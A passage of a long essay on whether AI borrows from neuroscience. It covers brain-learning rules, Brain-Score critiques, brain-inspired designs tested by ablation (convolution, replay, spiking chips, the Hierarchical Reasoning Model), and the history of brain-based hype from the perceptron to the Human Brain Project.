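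Hinton and McClelland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 tokens for each weight. A person who has taken in 200 million words by age 18 has 500,000 synapses for each word. Counting visual input narrows the difference but does not reverse it. A model has to fit a great deal of data into relatively few weights, while a brain has very little experience for its number of connections. Hinton had long pointed out that people have far more synapses than seconds in their lives. A learning rule could be excellent at one of these problems and poor at the other, and Song's simulations suggest that backpropagation is weak when data is scarce.

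His comparison of knowledge is also uneven. GPT-4 has read far more than any person, but the brain's connections also store how to walk, recognise faces and catch a ball, and there's no common unit for measuring all of this knowledge. The comparison does show that the brain's method isn't the only good one, so backpropagation's lack of biological realism is a weak reason to expect it to fail.

### Networks that predict brain recordings

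Some of the best-known evidence that artificial networks resemble brains comes from recordings of brain activity. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed the same images to monkeys and to artificial networks. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the responses of cells in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, more accurately, although nobody had trained them on the recordings.

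DiCarlo's group and others turned this into a public ranking, Brain-Score, in 2018. For each recorded cell, researchers find the weighted combination of a network's units that best matches its responses to some of the images. They then use that combination to predict its responses to the rest. In simplified form,

score = correlation between predicted and recorded responses / highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows

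The ranking combines results from several brain regions and compares mistakes in recognising objects. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language, and the best models predicted some brain recordings of people reading or listening almost as well as the noise in the recordings allowed.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised this reasoning in 2022, mainly because a network can predict a cell's responses for the wrong reason. In photographs, an object's shape usually goes with a particular texture. A network that recognises elephants by their skin could therefore predict the activity of a cell that responds to their outline, as long as every test image shows an ordinary elephant. An experimenter can separate shape from texture by showing a cat with an elephant's skin. People tend to see a cat, but many of the networks that did well on Brain-Score classified it as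 an elephant. Bowers and colleagues listed other well-known findings about human vision that the networks failed to reproduce, and called for more experiments that change one feature at a time. DiCarlo and other defenders replied that such findings could be added to the rankings, and that the critics had no rival model that could take in an image and predict anything. Both points are reasonable, but adding tests does not justify the conclusions people had already drawn from the old ones.

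The link with performance has also weakened. In 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found that once networks passed a certain accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, further gains made them worse at predicting the responses of cells in the inferior temporal cortex. Training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people use improved the match. The decline probably occurs because the most accurate networks find useful patterns that monkeys and people ignore. In language, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, with one common way of dividing the data, brain scans could be predicted better from a simple measure of how close together in time they were taken than from a language model.

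Researchers' choices can also create the resemblance between networks and brains. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained over 11,000 networks to keep track of their position. Most succeeded, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* quotes Khona as saying that deep learning offers insight into the brain "only after you inject a lot of biological knowledge into the model".

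### What could identify the learning rule

Even a perfect Brain-Score would describe a network after it had finished learning, so, like a wiring map, it could not show which learning rule had been used. In Schrimpf's study of language, some untrained networks with random weights predicted brain activity well above chance.

Tracking changes during learning is more informative. In 2020 Aran Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues trained about a thousand artificial networks with several learning rules, and found that a program could usually identify the rule used to train a network from changes in the network's activity over time. A similar animal study is under way. The McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026) describes how Lynn Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar taught monkeys and a network to identify the same objects and compared what happened in each. Learning a new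 object subtly changed the monkeys' visual processing.

Anatomy could rule out some candidates. Liao and colleagues propose checking which pathways between the two streams exist, and which of them change with learning:

| Learning rule | Connections it needs | Connections that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | Forward and backward | Forward only |
| Weight mirroring, in which feedback weights learn to match forward ones | Forward and backward | Forward and backward |
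| The MIT circuit | Forward, backward, and links each way between the two streams | All of them |

Evidence that feedback synapses change during learning would count against fixed random feedback, but it would not establish the MIT circuit, because the synapses might change for other reasons.

A more direct test would be to check whether a hidden cell's teaching signal depends on the strength of its connection to the next cell. Researchers could make a mouse's reward depend on the activity of one cell, B, then use light to find another cell, A, that excites it. They would record the signal at A's dendrites while the mouse learned to raise B's activity, artificially strengthen the connection from A to B, and record again. If the brain does something like backpropagation, the signal at A should grow, and it should change sign when the mouse has to lower B's activity instead. With fixed random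 feedback, strengthening the connection should not immediately change the signal for an error of the same size. With a broadcast reward, A should receive the same signal as its neighbours. If activity settles before synapses change, A's own firing should shift towards the useful level within a trial, even when a drug has blocked lasting changes at the synapses.

Much of the needed equipment exists. Daie and colleagues map connections with light. At the start of each session they choose a new cell to control the reward, so the mouse has to solve the credit assignment problem again every day. Harnett's group can record and disrupt the signals at the dendrites. The hard part would be strengthening one chosen connection in a living cortex without disturbing the others.

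## Designs borrowed from the brain, and what tests of them found

Even without knowing the brain's learning rule, engineers can copy how its cells are arranged, how they signal, or what they do during sleep. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the major leaps in AI all originated in neuroscience, from the first artificial neurons to the transformer.

It is easy to notice a resemblance to the brain after a design has succeeded. To find out whether the brain contributed anything, we can ask three questions:

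1. Did the biological finding come before the design?
2. Did it change the design?
3. Does the gain disappear when somebody removes the borrowed part?

Historical evidence can answer the first two questions. The last requires an ablation, which tests the network against a version without the borrowed part. For a fair test, both versions should have the same data and about the same size and computing time.

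### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Complex cells also responded to an edge at a particular angle, but over a wider range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells.

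In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network based on this arrangement. Its layers alternated between S-cells, named after simple cells, and C-cells, named after complex ones. All the S-cells in one sheet detected the same feature in different places, and a C-cell responded if any of the S-cells connected to it did, so the network could tolerate small shifts in the image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this general kind with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

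That year LeCun also published a comparison that comes close to a removal test. He trained five networks on 320 handwritten digits and tested them on another 160.

| Network | Adjustable weights | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 80% |
| One hidden layer, connected to the whole image | 3,214 | 87% |
| Two hidden layers, each unit connected to a small patch | 1,226 | 88.5% |
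| The same, with weights shared across positions in one layer | 1,132 | 94% |
| The same, with weights shared in both layers | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Connecting each unit to a small patch of the image, as in the visual cortex, helped the network classify only two or three more digits correctly out of 160. Sharing weights, which repeats the same feature detector across the image, helped much more. Hubel and Wiesel's work suggests that the brain also repeats feature detectors, but the brain has no known way to keep all the copies identical, so the most useful part of the design was an exact version of something the brain does only roughly.

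Other borrowed parts later turned out to be dispensable. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in a longer workshop report also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace pooling, the step that imitates complex cells, to the visual cortex. In 2014 Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues replaced pooling with ordinary convolution in larger steps and lost no accuracy on several image collections. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google classified images with a transformer whose design gave almost no priority to neighbouring parts of the picture. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but as well or better after pretraining on 300 million. It still applied the same weights to every patch, so weight sharing remained. The built-in structure helped most when data was scarce, which is also when people have the clearest advantage over machines.

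### Experience replay

An agent that learns a video game only from its latest moves is prone to catastrophic forgetting, because consecutive moments look alike. With experience replay, the agent stores each situation, the action it took, the reward and the situation that followed, then trains on random samples of these records.

Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in the early 1990s, and his reasons were practical. Experience is hard to obtain, so an agent should use it more than once. The best-known biological evidence came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept. DeepMind credited Lin in its first paper on its Atari-playing agent, in 2013. In the 2015 *Nature* version, it called replay "biologically inspired" and also cited the theory of complementary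 learning systems. Hints of replay in animals had appeared before 1994, but it is hard to argue that the biology produced the method.

Replay certainly helped, though. In the *Nature* paper, DeepMind turned it off for five games, and scores fell by more than 60% in each, including a drop from 317 to 10 in Breakout. A year later DeepMind published an agent that had no replay at all. Many copies of it played at once, so the network was always learning from a mixture of situations, and it outperformed the replay agents with less training time. The network seems to need variety, which can come from either replay or many simultaneous copies, though an animal can't use copies.

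Etter points out that the exact role of replay in animals is still unknown. He describes one hypothesis, that replay corrects for experiences an animal has had too rarely, which random sampling would not do. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues tried something a little closer to this, replaying most often the moments the network had predicted worst. This beat random replay in 41 of 49 games. They cited evidence that rats also replay some experiences more than others, although programmers had been ordering updates by the size of the error since 1993.

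### The transformer and pretraining

In a transformer, each token gives every other token a score for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose "it" gives "cat" a score of 2 and three other words a score of 0. The share for "cat" is 7.4/10.4, or 0.71, and each of the others gets about 0.10. The model then mixes information from the four words in those proportions, and this process is called attention.

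Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 for translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and they handled long sentences poorly. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public ten years later, Bahdanau recalled getting the idea from translation exercises at school, where his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts. Bengio added the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer around attention, largely because dropping word-by-word processing let them train on many words in parallel.

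Zador and colleagues say that attention draws on a principle of the cortex, that limited processing resources should go to the inputs that matter. But a transformer does not save resources this way. With 1,000 tokens, it computes up to a million scores at each step of attention, including scores for tokens it then mostly ignores. Fellous and colleagues are more careful. They call this version of attention rather abstract and note that current models, unlike brains, cut their input into tokens, multiply large dense tables of numbers, and make little use of feedback. No particular finding about the brain shaped the transformer, so researchers cannot test the value of a borrowed part by removing it.

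Pretraining has a similar history. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text to measure how predictable English is, and speech recognition engineers were using word prediction by the 1970s. The large gains since 2018 came mainly from more text, larger models and faster chips. Some neuroscientists think the brain also learns by prediction, but engineers didn't need that theory to develop pretraining.

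### Spiking networks and brain-like chips

Biology shaped the whole design of spiking networks, whose units behave more like nerve cells than those in ordinary networks do. Each unit adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. When it isn't sending a pulse, it in principle uses almost no energy. The hoped-for gain is lower energy use, so a spiking network should be compared with an ordinary network that is equally accurate.

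Many papers count only arithmetic. If a spiking network runs for T time steps and each unit fires in a fraction r of them, a connection needs T × r additions, while an ordinary network needs one multiplication and one addition. In 2014 the engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that a 32-bit addition costs about 0.9 picojoules and a multiplication 3.7. With T at 6 and r at 0.2,

spiking: 6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.1 picojoules

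ordinary: 0.9 + 3.7 = 4.6 picojoules

This fourfold saving leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weight, which is about 10 picojoules even from a small memory nearby. If the spiking chip fetches the weight for every pulse, its total becomes 13.1 picojoules, against 14.6 for the ordinary network. Six time steps can carry only seven different values, from zero to six pulses, so in a fair comparison the ordinary network may use short whole numbers too. Its arithmetic then takes very little energy, and its total falls to about 10 picojoules, against 12 for the spiking chip.

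In 2024, Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong estimated when spiking networks save energy, counting the energy used by memory and data movement. For one image network run over six time steps, they found that more than 93% of units would have to be silent at any moment for spikes to save energy on most hardware. In a 2025 revision, they put the upper limit on the average firing rate at 6.4% for networks that run for 5 to 10 time steps.

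Some chips keep memory beside the processing units, as the brain does, which changes how much energy and time a network needs. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from one such chip, Loihi. Ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from it, but some networks with feedback and precisely timed spikes used far less energy and time than conventional methods. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, the chip's successor. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. However, they had changed the model as well as the chip, and the model was tiny by current standards.

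SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, is much larger. They built it by converting an existing language model with 7 billion weights. Given inputs of 4 million tokens, it began replying more than 100 times sooner than the original. The speedup came from replacing full attention with a kind that needs less computation. The model ran on conventional graphics chips, which don't benefit from spikes.

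Fellous and colleagues, who want more work on such hardware, said in January 2026 that today's brain-like accelerator chips could handle only small recognition tasks, partly because their memory costs over 20 times as much per bit as the memory used for large models. They suggest letting each spike carry several bits, and concede that regular, layer-by-layer updating may remain the best compromise. Doing both would give up two of the most brain-like features. Etter describes another option, memristors, which are tiny components whose electrical resistance stores a weight. They vary from one to the next, wear out, and are hard to adjust by the small, exact amounts that most learning rules require. For now, brain-like hardware seems most promising for sensors and small battery-powered devices, where very little happens most of the time.

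### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their design drew on three observations about the brain: higher areas of the cortex deal with more abstract matters over longer periods, different levels work at different rhythms, and feedback lets the brain refine its first answer. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that no part of their model corresponds to a particular brain rhythm.

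The model, HRM for short, has two modules, which are small transformers of the same design. Each keeps a running state. The fast module updates its state z_L several times while the slow module's state z_H stays fixed, and then the slow module updates once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, puzzle), repeated

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

The slow module is supposed to plan and the fast one to work out details. In the reported experiments, each pass had two cycles, and in each cycle the fast module ran twice and the slow one once, making six runs per pass. The model then output an answer and a signal to stop or continue. If it continued, it carried both modules' states into the next pass, up to a maximum of 16 passes. With four layers in each module, a network with 27 million weights could therefore perform up to 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers' worth of computation. During training, the program compared the answer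 after each pass with the correct one and updated the weights before the next pass.

The designers computed those updates by sending the error back only through the last run of each module. Exact backpropagation would have needed a record of all the runs, which they argued a brain is unlikely to keep. The shortcut is mathematically sound if the modules' states have stopped changing by the last run.

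Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, usually quoted as 41%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. An ordinary transformer the same size as HRM scored 21%, but HRM added both the two modules and the variable number of passes, so the comparison could not show which had helped. HRM solved 55% of hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples. It came close to perfect only with 3.8 million, so the claim that it did so with 1,000 is wrong.

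They also compared the model with a mouse. Neuroscientists can measure how many independent directions a group of cells' activity varies in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 4²/4, or 4. If one has a variance of 9 and the other three have 1 each, the ratio is 12²/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies along a single direction. In the trained HRM, the slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast one 30, a factor of 2.98 before rounding. In an untrained copy, both were near 41. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. HRM's designers called this a close match to their model's factor but conceded that the evidence was only correlational.

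### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which organises the ARC tests, ran the model on puzzles that nobody can train on. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 set and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The fall from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set was at the high end of what ARC Prize would expect from a change of puzzles, but a model that had only memorised the public set would have done far worse. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model.

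They then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of weights, and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and it matched HRM when each made only one pass. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Running the fast and slow modules either more often or less often made HRM's results worse.

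Repeated refinement mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

ARC Prize also examined HRM's training data, which included the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles but not the answers it had to find. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, dropping 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. To solve a puzzle, HRM gets the new grid and an identification number, but not the worked examples. It must already have learned what the number means by training on up to 1,000 altered versions of those examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number is new to it. A person looks at three examples and works out the rule, and a language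 model can at least read them in its input, so HRM's behaviour while learning is less human than that of the models it beat.

Later studies also found no benefit from the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one. The resulting model performed as well or slightly better, and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also point out that HRM's training shortcut closely resembles how engineers already train diffusion models, and that the error still has to travel back through the layers of each module, which has long been hard to reconcile with how brains work. Liao and Poggio are not opposed to borrowing from biology, as they also worked on the MIT circuit that builds its own feedback.

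*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that networks that repeatedly refined a single state did about as well on Sudoku as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), and one did slightly better. Networks without refinement did much worse. Rodrigues and Kang also replaced or erased the states of HRM's fast and slow modules partway through a problem. On Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution. On mazes, swapping in the fast module's state from another maze destroyed about half of the valid paths, while swapping the slow module's state had little effect until the last step. So the slow module does not consistently hold the plan, although the comparison with the cortex suggests it should.

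### A smaller network without the brain argument

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, kept HRM's repeated refinement and dropped most of the rest of its design. In her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), one network does the work of HRM's two. She interprets its two states as the current answer and working notes, rather than as levels of a hierarchy. They are like the digits written into a Sudoku and the pencil marks in the corners. The network improves the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer. TRM also keeps HRM's corrections after each pass and a simpler version of its method for deciding when to stop.

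TRM, with 7 million weights, scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. These are her own figures, so the fair comparison is with HRM's public score, not its 32% on hidden puzzles. The ablations used hard Sudokus, 1,000 of them for training.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
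| With four layers instead of two | 79.5% |
| With seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| With one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| With HRM's shortcut for sending errors back | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Restoring the shortcut in place of exact backpropagation through each round of refinement lowered the score by 31 points, more than any other change. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut as closer to the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the states were still changing when HRM applied it. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) supports her argument and adds that HRM tends to stay in the first stable state it reaches, whether or not the solution is right.

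It is fairer to say that the useful part of HRM has a counterpart in the brain than that it came from there. Refinement by feedback was among the three observations the designers started from, but the Universal Transformer had already combined repeated passes with a learned decision to stop in 2018, a similarity ARC Prize notes. Unlike HRM in training, a brain also gets no correct answer to compare with after each pass.

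So far, the tests have used small networks and grid puzzles. TRM did worse with more layers, probably because it overfitted so few examples, and Jolicoeur-Martineau says she has no theory of why repetition beats a bigger network. *Mela* (2026) restores a hierarchy based on neuroscience, citing doubts about whether TRM can scale. Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced a language model with a billion weights and two nested modules, and said it needs a thousandth of the training text that leading models require. That would be a large gain in sample efficiency, but the figure is the company's own. Someone would have to train a single-module version on the same text before crediting the gain to the hierarchy.

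### The case for borrowing more

The two *NeuroAI and Beyond* papers grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and officials. Zador and colleagues grant that larger models may well keep improving, but they argue that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps and that neuroscience has something specific to offer for each.

Machines handle the physical world badly, and no robot can yet make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Animals' brains and bodies evolved together, so the body leaves the brain less to do. Springy tendons store energy during a stride, for example, and the retina compresses an image before sending it on. Robot makers, by contrast, usually have one team design the body and another the controller. Like Dupoux and colleagues, the group recommends that machines learn by watching and then acting.

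The second gap is learning after deployment. Besides fast and slow memory, the proposal includes a hierarchy of control, with simple reflexes beneath flexible planning. When you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the other way in about 10 milliseconds, too fast to involve the cortex. If you put on new glasses, the reflex is slightly wrong, and the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days. The new setting then moves to the faster circuit. A robot built like this could learn slowly and react quickly, and engineers could prove that its lowest level was safe. The proposal would also replace random starting weights with something like the genomic bottleneck.

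The third is energy. They put the training of a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours and the brain's power at 20 watts. Over 18 years a brain uses

20 watts × 158,000 hours = 3.2 megawatt-hours

so one training run would power about 16,000 brains from birth to adulthood. That overstates the waste, because millions of people can use one trained model and every child has to learn from the beginning. But it leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

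Etter concentrates on learning rules. In the cortex, some inhibitory cells block signals in the upper dendrites, and others switch off those blockers when something important happens. He thinks this arrangement could combine a general signal that it is time to learn with local information about what to change. But most of the results he reviews show only that a network can take on a brain-like feature without performing worse. For example, a brain cell generally either excites other cells or inhibits them. Artificial networks that obey this restriction can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition also keeps signals in a suitable range. That result is useful to neuroscientists, but it gives engineers no reason to adopt the restriction.

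He admits a long history of failed attempts to put neuroscience into machines, and suggests that the failures often reflect how little we understand the brain. That may be true, but if we treat successes as evidence for borrowing from the brain and blame failures only on our limited knowledge of it, no result could count against borrowing.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, the co-developer of temporal-difference learning, wrote the best-known argument on the other side. In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods with more computing power overtook those programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess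 champion in 1997 mainly by searching very large numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

The image transformer fits this pattern, since training on 300 million pictures made up for the structure it lacked. The ARC puzzles do too, since frontier language models nearly matched people on the first set without HRM's two modules. Even some of the robotics that Zador and colleagues list as early progress, such as drones that can race against champions, came from reinforcement learning with extensive simulated practice.

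But Sutton was warning against building in what people think they know about a subject, or about their own thinking. He recommended general methods of learning and search, and a learning rule taken from the brain could be one of those. His own method drew partly on experiments on conditioned animals, and he counted convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems retain. HRM's planner and worker look much more like what he was warning against.

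His lesson also assumes that more data and computing power will keep becoming available. Trained on 1,000 Sudokus, TRM did worse when it was made bigger. A robot learning to handle plates can't repeat a failed attempt a million times unless it has a good enough simulation to practise in. Adding data won't, by definition, produce a machine that learns as much as a child from as little experience, though spending more computation on the same data might.

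Zador and colleagues attribute the poor record to neuroscience's lack of adequate tools until recently. Researchers can now map the brain's wiring, control chosen cells with light, and record thousands of cells at once. The earlier lack of tools is a reasonable explanation for why AI has borrowed so little from neuroscience in the past 30 years. The new tools are a weaker reason to expect more borrowing, because convolution, the most successful borrowed design, came from the work of Hubel and Wiesel, who recorded one cell at a time with a single electrode. Better tools have since produced far more facts about the brain, but so far nothing as useful to engineers.

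Outsiders could see whether the programme meets some of its goals. Within five years, its supporters want shared benchmarks for continual learning, and memory systems that work at several speeds and that engineers can test as modules inside existing AI systems. Such a module could also be removed to test whether it helps, preferably by someone who didn't design it.

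## How the brain has been used to describe and promote neural networks

Engineers can keep using a name taken from the brain after removing the part of the network it described. They still call the units of a transformer neurons, for example, although no particular finding about nerve cells shaped the transformer's design. This habit dates from the early days of the field, as do much larger claims about the brain in press releases, proposals and company statements. To judge such a claim, we need to know what the system could do when the claim was made.

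### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron, a network that learned to classify images. Light sensors fed a layer of units through random connections, and each unit's signal supported one answer or another. A unit's signal grew stronger with use, and it grew fastest when the perceptron gave the answer that the signal supported.

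In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", and a *New Yorker* piece that called it "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised". Another *Times* article that month was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

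The demonstration was much more modest. Nobody had built the machine yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an ordinary IBM computer. He showed the simulation 100 squares, each on the left or the right of a field, and it named the correct side 97 times. According to Olazaran, it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size, because it judged two images alike if they overlapped, whatever their shape.

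Rosenblatt was more hopeful about shapes. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, published that summer, he calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each answer would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time after practice on 100 of each (Rosenblatt, 1958). It would still have relied on overlap, since a new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the practice squares had to cover the field well.

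There was even less evidence that the perceptron taught itself. Rosenblatt admits in his article that the perceptrons he had simulated could not form groups unaided and ended up giving the same answer to everything. He had recently proved that a modified version, whose memories faded, would sort images into meaningful groups without help, but the simulations to check this were still in progress. Yet the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced in July that a system able to identify its surroundings without human training had been "successfully demonstrated and proven". The newsletter went to government agencies and contractors, and much of its wording matches Rosenblatt's article, so newspapers were not solely to blame for the exaggeration.

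Rosenblatt also wrote that, with one exception, the perceptron contradicted nothing known about the nervous system. The exception was the lasting change in a unit's strength. Nobody had identified anything in the brain that corresponded to it, and he thought it would be very hard to detect. The perceptron learned through this change, so the comparison with the brain depended most on the part of the model with the least biological support.

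Four years later, Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma headline had announced a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", and Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, had indeed begun with questions about how the brain stores information. He had also warned in his summer article not to expect practical uses soon. But he opened the same article by saying that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine with human qualities, and Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes the talk of conscious brains from an assembly line to Rosenblatt himself.

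Many short histories say that these exaggerations discredited neural networks and ended their funding. Olazaran thinks this account leaves out too much. Rosenblatt openly acknowledged his machine's limits, and his critics were competing for the same money. They favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and their own grand promises show that hype does not require comparisons with the brain. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted one of them, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

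### Programs named after mental powers

Drew McDermott, then at MIT, complained about his own field's language in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He was writing mostly about symbolic programs. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the central passage, in which McDermott objects to a researcher calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", because the researcher is assuming what he ought to prove and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

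He also spent three pages on the harmless-looking phrase "is a", according to Dr. Dobb's. A program might link "canary" to "bird" with the label "is a". The link only has to let the program copy facts from one entry to the other, so that if birds have wings, canaries do too. But a reader who sees "a canary is a bird" may credit the program with knowing what a bird is.

The same test works on neural networks. If we rename a transformer's attention G0034, nothing in its arithmetic of scores and shares suggests concentrating. If the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules had been called G0034 and G0035, readers would have been slower to assume that one of them made plans. "Learning" does better on the test, because we can show that a network's performance improves with practice, but we can't infer from the word whether a network improves in the same way as a person.

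The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's complaint in 2021 and extended it to modern benchmarks. GLUE, the set of comprehension tasks on which the BabyLM models did poorly, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. A high score shows that a model does well on those tasks, but the name can easily lead people to think that the model understands language.

McDermott ended by saying he believed other fields had faults just as bad. He may have been right, but few other fields name their tools after mental abilities that everyone thinks they already understand.

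### From "neural networks" to "deep learning"

One successful renaming of the field dropped the reference to the brain. By the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion, and researchers had trouble publishing papers about them. From about 2006 Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others increasingly wrote about "deep" networks and "deep learning". "Deep learning" was an existing term, but it now became the name of a movement.

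FastML reports that Jordan was pleased with the rebranding. To him, "deep" just meant that a system had layers, as many engineered systems do, and he hoped future terms would be even drier. He also wanted people to build layered systems from parts other than "neurons". By McDermott's test, the new name is a partial improvement, since anyone can count layers.

The brain soon reappeared in publicity for neural networks. In June 2012 Google described some of its research under the title "Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I." The network had a billion connections and trained for three days on 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. One unit came to respond to cats. Used alone as a cat detector, it was right about 75% of the time on a test where always answering "no" would have scored about 65%. After Google's researchers trained the network further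 on labelled photographs, it chose the right category out of about 20,000 for 15.8% of new photographs, a large improvement on earlier systems.

The network was not a simulation of a brain in the neuroscientist's sense, because it had no spikes and its weights changed by an engineering procedure that nobody had observed in a brain. Google pointed out that an adult's brain has about 100,000 times as many connections, but it called its research team Google Brain until 2023.

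### The Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists have made promises of this kind too. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, told a TED audience that building a human brain was not impossible and could be done in ten years. He meant a detailed, cell-by-cell computer simulation. Four years later the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project was also supposed to produce new medicine and brain-like computers.

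In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and several hundred more signed later. The immediate cause was a plan to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core of the project. The signatories considered the project too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission reviewed it properly. Many doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to make a useful simulation of a whole one.

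A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. It recommended new management and found that public statements had raised unrealistic expectations. The project replaced its three-man leadership, which included Markram, and moved towards building shared tools for neuroscientists.

The Human Brain Project had cost about €600 million when it ended in September 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, two large brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It did not simulate a human brain. The best-known simulation by Henry Markram's own group, from a related Swiss project in 2015, covered about 31,000 cells of a young rat's cortex, and a human brain has around three million times as many.

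That simulation reproduced several patterns of electrical activity that researchers had recorded in real tissue. But it did not learn to do anything, so even a perfect version three million times the size would have shown little about learning unless somebody had also supplied the rules by which its synapses change. The project's tools made it a respectable piece of science, but they were not what Markram had promised in 2009.

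### Raising money in 2025 and 2026

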